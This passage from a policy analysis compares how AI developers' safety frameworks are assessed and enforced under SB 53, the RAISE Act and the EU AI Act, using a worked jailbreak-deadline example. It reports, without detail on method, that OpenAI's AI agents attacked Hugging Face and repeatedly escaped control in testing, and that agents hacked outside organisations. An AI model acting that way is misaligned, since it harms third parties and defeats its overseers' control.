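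Three companies provide very little evidence on whether signing the Code of Practice leads to more specific security clauses. Even if signing made no difference, there would be a one-in-three chance that the vaguest clause of the three belonged to Meta, which did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI do not strengthen the case. Both signed, but Anthropic removed the list of attackers from its voluntary policy, and OpenAI names none in its compliance framework. Meta is also subject to more than SB 53, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that did not sign the Code. Meta may have described its security to the AI Office in an unpublished document.

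New York's "in detail" requirement, which takes effect in January, may be a better test of whether a state law can produce precise security wording without the Code. If Meta's next framework names controls and attackers while Meta remains outside the Code, that would suggest a state law can.

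## How outside assessors scored the frameworks

Outside assessors have applied their own criteria to the same frameworks, and their results are a useful check on the five-question test. They also cover developers beyond the five compared so far, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Most of them read documents from 2025, so their results mainly show how specific the frameworks were before SB 53 took effect.

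### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI published in December 2025. They scored the twelve developers that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, where 25 means sparse detail, 50 a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 substantial detail. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

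Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16, and the median was 18. A company that copied the highest-scoring practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

The 54 percent figure shows that companies could have written better frameworks in 2025, because some company had already written each part. It is weaker evidence that they could have followed a better framework. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The researchers suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

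The overall scores are also a poor guide to safeguards, since they depend on matters such as whether a company has a risk officer. SaferAI's scores for individual criteria are more useful here.

| What SaferAI scored | Highest score, deployment safeguards | Highest score, security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards overall | 40 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 74 (Amazon) |
| Proof that they are strong enough | 25 (six companies) | 50 (Amazon) |
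| Outside verification | 25 (OpenAI, G42) | 25 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Required strength, in words | 75 (OpenAI) | 90 (G42) |
| Required strength, in numbers | 10 | 50 for Google DeepMind, one of two companies above zero |

The overall score for a type of safeguard depends mostly on how precisely the framework defines the safeguards for each tier, and partly on proof that they are strong enough. On deployment safeguards, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 50 for definition, 25 for proof and 40 overall, which fits weights of about 60 and 40 percent. In terms of the five-question test, the measure and the trigger therefore count for more than the evidence. The researchers scored the standard separately under risk analysis, shown in the last two rows of the table.

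Amazon scored highest on security, although its promise of "appropriate safeguards" is vague. Its framework has nearly three pages on security, lists the encryption standards Amazon uses, and describes how the company checks some of its protections with formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves). Microsoft was next with 49, Meta scored 10, and xAI and Naver scored 0.

The researchers attribute the gap between 74 and 40 to cybersecurity's longer history, but the gap depends heavily on Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 on both types of safeguard. OpenAI's May 2026 compliance framework, which is specific about security and vague about misuse, therefore seems to depart from its earlier text and not just follow an industry habit.

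Some scores depend on how the assessor classified a sentence. SaferAI found no company with a measurable minimum for its deployment safeguards, yet xAI's August 2025 framework included its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions. SaferAI may have treated that limit as measuring the model's risk rather than as a standard for its safeguards. Similarly, Meta earned 75 for the strength of security it required at each tier, partly because it limited access at the critical tier to a few experts. Under the five-question test, that limit is a security measure because it doesn't specify an attacker.

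SaferAI also assessed whether a framework contains a promise, not whether the promise is good. Its researchers disclose that the organisation helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall with 24 percent.

### What companies already did before the Code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that companies were already doing what the Code would ask of them. It matches the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with relevant passages from the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. Most of the measures are matched with passages from at least five companies.

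This result does not show that the Code mostly repeated what companies already did and so would change little. Stelling and colleagues did not assess whether the passages would satisfy the draft, and five companies are fewer than half of those they studied. The final Code replaced the draft on 10 July 2025, a day before the study came out.

The other assessments help to show which safeguard measures had strong precedents. METR, which found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks and protection of model weights in eleven, found other elements less often:

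| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Naming some safeguards was therefore normal practice before SB 53, and the Code's requirement to describe them in general terms added little. The frameworks contained much less precedent for the Code's requirements that deployment safeguards withstand attack and that the Model Report explain how they do so. No company scored above 25 on SaferAI's criterion for proof that its deployment safeguards were sufficient. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify them, and both left it optional. System cards may have contained more, but SaferAI did not score them.

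This also helps reconcile the mapping study with CSET's view that the Code goes far beyond industry practice. A measure with precedents at five companies can still be new to the rest, and a company may have a precedent for every safeguard without having tested any of them as the Code requires. Collecting scattered good practices into one document would raise the typical standard, judging by the difference between 18 and 54 percent.

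METR sets a low bar for counting an element as part of a framework. It includes xAI among the eleven frameworks that protect model weights, while SaferAI gave xAI 0 percent for its security safeguards because the text offered no detail beyond "appropriate information security standards". Both readings are reasonable, so the count of elements could rise even if frameworks describe them with no precision.

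### Two editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers eight companies and evidence up to 8 November 2025, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Safety frameworks are one of six subjects in each edition, and the panel gives each company a single letter grade for them.

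| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Documents on the July grading sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Voluntary policy of April 2026 and compliance framework of March 2026 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Preparedness Framework of April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | The old framework and its replacement of April 2026 |
| xAI | D+ | D | Risk Management Framework of August 2025 |

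The index uses the American grading system, in which a B- is worth 2.7 points and a C is worth 2.0. The average for these five companies barely changed, rising from 1.90 to 1.94.

The July edition says that the five companies published and updated "fuller frameworks" as the American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The institute does not define "fuller". The finding is also hard to match with the grading sheets for OpenAI and xAI, which list documents from 2025 but omit xAI's December 2025 rewrite and OpenAI's compliance framework, published six days before the evidence deadline.

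The panel's comments on safeguards changed less than the frameworks did. In December it asked Anthropic for clearer evidence that its deployment and security safeguards work, and for measurable thresholds instead of qualitative ones. In July it again asked for measurable thresholds, although it judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. In December it asked OpenAI to define when safeguards apply, and in both editions it asked the company to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable. In July it credited Google DeepMind for matching its tiers to RAND's security levels. In December it criticized xAI for not explaining which safeguards would follow when a model crossed a threshold, and in July reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

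Reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but found its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Meta had become more precise about its safeguards against biological weapons by adding minimum refusal rates. Reviewers may have thought these rates too low, but the index's published summary does not mention them. It instead criticises Meta's thresholds as "undisclosed" and thresholds across the industry as rarely quantitative.

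The criteria for frameworks stayed the same in both editions. They are the four groups that SaferAI uses, and safeguards belong to the group on treating risks. Other conditions changed:

- The panel shrank from eight members to seven. Six served on both.
- In July, the grading sheets set provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law beside the companies' documents, where the earlier edition had used only the Code. The institute told reviewers to treat these as context, but someone who has just read a legal requirement may judge a vague promise more harshly.
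- Reviewers chose their own weights for the four groups in both editions, so even the same person could have weighed safeguards differently the second time.

Two grades changed without a new framework. xAI fell from D+ to D, although the July sheets list the framework that was already current in November. Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D- without publishing a framework, partly because reviewers gave it credit for having dedicated safety teams. A one-step change in grade is therefore not enough to show that a framework's text improved or got worse.

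### Fuller frameworks with weaker promises

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides better evidence on change by tracing commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. It counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, force or consequences, who carries it out, or what the company discloses.

Companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. A single revision can add some commitments while weakening or removing others. Anthropic's version 3.0 added 26 commitments and weakened, removed or moved 56. Meta's replacement framework of April 2026 compared more favourably, adding 57 commitments and strengthening slightly more than it weakened.

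Some of the weakened commitments became less precise. Google DeepMind's tier for AI research once referred to doubling the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. A later version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though the company's announcement described its tiers as "sharpened".

Zhu also separated the revisions that companies completed before SB 53 took effect from later ones. The share of weakened commitments was 78 percent before and 72 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu's figures for Anthropic cover its voluntary policy and not its compliance framework, which complicates the comparison. Without Anthropic, the totals in Zhu's table give 75 percent before and 60 percent after. This hints at improvement, but there are only five revisions in each period, and a single revision accounts for many changes.

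These figures combine all types of commitment, including those on testing, governance and disclosure, so a fall in the share of weakened commitments would not prove that descriptions of safeguards had improved.

Zhu mainly examines whether companies disclose changes to their frameworks. In the eight revisions that companies published with some account of what had changed, 64 percent of material changes were either missing from the account or described too vaguely for a reader to identify the change and its direction. The accounts gave no indication at all of 30 percent of material changes. Companies were more likely to leave out weakened commitments than strengthened ones (70 percent against 52 percent, counting vague descriptions as omissions). An assessor who works from a company's own summary will therefore tend to overrate its new framework. xAI published no account of any of its four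 revisions in the study, including the June 2026 revision that deleted its 1-in-20 limit.

### The graders and how far they agreed

One SaferAI researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. The team did not publish how often its members disagreed before these discussions, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable a single score is. It did publish its reasoning and quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them. The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers' grades differed when the average was a C+.

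Zhu reports agreement in more detail, but the other coders were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The models agreed almost perfectly with the final coding on whether a change was material. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced it, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, which Zhu uses as the lowest acceptable level. On a sample of fifty cases, the models' coding gave the share of weakened commitments as 77 and 78 percent, compared with 85 percent in the final coding. The direction of the finding therefore seems reliable, though its exact size seems uncertain.

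The assessments are also not fully independent of one another. Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos worked on both the SaferAI scores and the study of the Code's third draft. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and drew on its evidence, though the institute's own panel chose the grades. One panel member founded Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws. The assessments' shared finding that frameworks lack measurable thresholds is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

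SaferAI and the institute's panel shared criteria but still disagreed on some frameworks. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while in the same month the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. SaferAI attributes such differences to other assessors' use of broader evidence, such as research output and model cards. That explains differences in companies' overall grades better than differences in the grades for their frameworks alone.

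All of these assessors judged what companies wrote. SaferAI notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

### The compliance frameworks

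No assessment from the second half of 2026 appears to score the compliance frameworks separately. SaferAI updated its company ratings in July, according to the Future of Life Institute, and may have started to include the frameworks. In its 2025 study, SaferAI assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. The institute's July panel received both Anthropic documents but gave them one grade, so Anthropic's rise from C+ to B- could reflect either document. The institute's July edition gives some detail on the compliance framework, which defines the risks it covers partly by SB 53's figures for deaths and damage and applies mainly to models that Anthropic has released.

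Changes to that framework would be even harder to score. Zhu found that its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the framework. Outsiders can read what Anthropic says it changed, but cannot compare the wording unless someone kept a copy.

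## What enforcement does to precise wording

Both state laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The state's Attorney General can therefore sue if the company breaks any commitment in it, so a drafter has to consider what would happen if the company failed to meet each one.

### Fines and who can seek them

| Conduct | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
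| Breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | No separate fine, but evidence on whether the provider met Article 55 |
| Publishing a framework that falls short of the law | The same | The same | No general duty to publish |
| Misleading statements | The same, with a good-faith exception | The same, with a good-faith exception | Fines for giving the AI Office wrong, incomplete or misleading information |

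The California figure comes from the law firm O'Melveny. The New York figures come from the act's penalty clause, which ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

The ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk and, for large developers, whether it follows its framework. An exception protects statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest statement by an executive who never checked the facts may not qualify. The exception covers only statements, so a company that tried hard to follow its framework and failed has no similar defence, although in New York its effort might reduce the fine.

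New York's penalty clause mentions only large developers, and O'Melveny describes California's in the same way. A smaller frontier developer that misled the public about catastrophic risk would break the law but apparently not face these fines. The New York State Senate's text rules out private lawsuits, so a campaign group that spots a broken promise has to persuade the Attorney General to act. The state's new AI office can impose fines, of $1,000 a day, only over the disclosure statement that large developers must file. Even if the office writes rules on how detailed a framework must be, it would depend on the Attorney General to punish a vague one.

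European fines can be far larger. A company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could owe €600 million at the maximum rate of 3 percent, whereas a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of $20 billion in revenue. Before imposing a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, a condition that neither state law attaches to breaking a framework. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to it.

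### Why a lawyer might advise vague wording

A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and a breach is easier to prove. Suppose a company's framework promises to fix jailbreaks within 72 hours, and the company fixes 40 a year and meets the deadline 98 percent of the time. If the fixes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one late fix in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent, so the company would break its framework in more years than not despite an excellent record. If it had promised to fix jailbreaks "promptly", it would probably never break that promise. Because the law lets companies choose their own wording, a cautious lawyer will recommend the vaguer promise.

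The size of the fines weakens this argument for the largest developers, which could easily pay $1 million. But a court finding that a company broke an AI safety law would damage its reputation and could help plaintiffs in other lawsuits, and this harm does not shrink as the company grows.

### A deadline missed by a day

Two invented companies run the same filter against biological weapons. Their frameworks differ in one sentence:

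> **Company A:** "We fix every confirmed jailbreak of our biology filter within 72 hours."

> **Company B:** "We fix confirmed jailbreaks of our biology filter promptly."

Suppose Company A promises to fix confirmed jailbreaks within 72 hours, Company B promises to fix them promptly, and both take 96 hours to fix the same one. Company A has broken its framework in California and, from January, in New York, and the Attorney General can prove it with two timestamps. To win against Company B, the Attorney General would have to convince a court that four days is not prompt, and would probably fail. The companies behaved identically, but Company A faces the greater legal risk because it told the public more. That risk is modest in practice, because a harmless delay of one day should attract a small fine or none.

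Company A's next public report poses a greater risk. If it claims that the company met all its deadlines, the claim will be false. The good-faith exception would help if a faulty tracking system had recorded the wrong time, but not if the security team had already flagged the delay.

If the fix had taken six weeks, Company B would be exposed too, because "promptly" would be hard to defend and repeating it afterwards could mislead the public about how the company manages the risk. Vague wording therefore protects a company much better against small failures than against large ones. Precise wording also helps after a disaster, because a company that met its 72-hour deadline every time can show that it did what it promised. Company B would have to defend "promptly" before a judge who already knows that a disaster followed.

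The EU treats the two companies more equally. Missing the deadline does not by itself infringe the AI Act. The AI Office would ask whether a four-day gap left the model adequately protected, and the answer is the same for both. If both companies had signed the Code, Company A would also have to record that it had departed from its framework.

Company A could have avoided most of the trouble with a better sentence:

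> "We fix at least 95 percent of confirmed jailbreaks of our biology filter within 72 hours, counted over each calendar year, and we suspend the biology functions if a fix takes longer than seven days."

With 40 jailbreaks a year, the new sentence allows two late fixes. A company that is on time 98 percent of the time would have more than two late fixes in about 5 percent of years, compared with a 55 percent chance of breaking the original promise. The new sentence is also more informative, because it limits the worst case. It still leaves open when a jailbreak counts as "confirmed", so a company could delay confirmation to delay the deadline. To address this, a drafter can borrow wording from New York's rule on reporting critical safety incidents, which starts its 72-hour deadline when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so.

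### Does the law punish vagueness as well?

Defenders of the state laws can argue that a vague framework may itself be illegal, since both states can fine a large developer for publishing a document that does not comply. This argument is weak in California, where the statute requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" ten subjects and does not name patching among them. Company B's sentence therefore almost certainly complies there. The words "in detail" in New York's law give its Attorney General a better argument.

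Even in New York, the penalties may favour vague wording. The act does not explain how to count violations. If a vague framework counts as one violation, it costs at most $1 million. If each missed deadline is a separate violation, five of them could cost $13 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other four. A court would probably set much lower amounts, but a lawyer advising a company has to consider the maximum.

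Another reply is that a company cannot quietly retreat from a precise promise, because it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Company A would have to disclose that it had replaced "72 hours" with "promptly". However, the California Legislature set no standard for the justification and gave no official the power to reject it. The 30 days also start when the company makes the change, so it could loosen a clause, release a model the next day and publish the new text four weeks later. It is unclear whether the company must follow the old text in the meantime.

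This rule helps keep precise promises in place once companies have made them, but it also makes cautious companies less likely to make them. Company A must justify any retreat in public, while Company B, which started with "promptly", never has to explain itself.

The strongest counterargument is that writing "promptly" gains Company B little in the EU. The AI Office reads a signatory's full text and can ask how long each fix took, and Article 55 applies whatever the signatory promises.

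*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the EU's evaluation unit at 36 staff, which limits how closely the unit can read long documents from many companies. A company can be precise with the AI Office and vague in public, and only the public text binds it under SB 53.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 concerned an ambiguous trigger for safeguards. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that this rating triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes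 watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability, based on proxy tests and the opinion of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

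Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, wrote that he did not find the criteria ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny any investigation.

This is the best available evidence that vague wording helps a company. If the clause had plainly stated whether high cyber capability was enough on its own, either the Midas Project or OpenAI would have been clearly wrong, and the dispute would have been short. The ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence it would not have had under a clear clause. But OpenAI still faced the accusation and the publicity, and readers of the framework could not have learned its interpretation until the model was released.

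The same allegation would be harder to bring today, because the critics treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding and OpenAI has since published a separate compliance framework for SB 53.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

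SB 53 would have fit the case poorly, because Hugging Face reported nothing close to the harm in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The older laws also offer broader remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The fines are the smaller part of the case. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and refers to more than 80 times the company lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of these once per defendant, the fines would total roughly $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53.

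The part of the complaint that matters most to drafters alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. People who argue for vague wording consider such general assurances safe. If Bonta wins on this point, "we monitor our models robustly" could expose a company to more liability than a narrow promise that it sometimes fails to keep. The allegations are still unproven. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

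### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August and has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler. These channels matter for wording because an employee can report a gap between a company's document and its practice that the text alone would not reveal.

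In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission took a harder tone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers needed to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over specific incidents.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the report without having verified it independently, says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. If the account is right, it supports the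 European reply to the argument for vagueness, since the regulator responded to inadequate documents by demanding better information. The routine procedures in California and New York would not have produced that exchange.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office may not be able to go further on the incidents themselves, because both happened during testing, which lawyers told reporters falls under the AI Act's research exemption. By early December the AI Office appeared to have fined no provider of an advanced model.

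### Whether anyone can check

Critics of SB 53 object that it makes companies accountable for their promises but gives nobody a way to verify them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor. He said a company adopts a voluntary plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. For his own complaint, the Midas Project could compare two public documents but could not test OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

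The California Attorney General has stronger tools but still reports trouble getting information. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. That is one side's account, but it suggests that checking a framework after an incident can be slow even for a state with legal powers.

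According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors.

Supporters can answer that the law provides other checks. Publication lets rivals, journalists and groups such as the Midas Project look for inconsistencies, and the ban on misleading statements makes a false account risky. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations and lets them recover their lawyers' fees if they win a retaliation suit. These employees are among the people best placed to know whether a safeguard works.

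The answer is fair, but it works much better for precise promises. An engineer at Company A knows on Thursday morning that the company has missed its deadline. An engineer at Company B may dislike a four-day delay, but neither she nor the lawyer she asks can tell whether it violates the framework.
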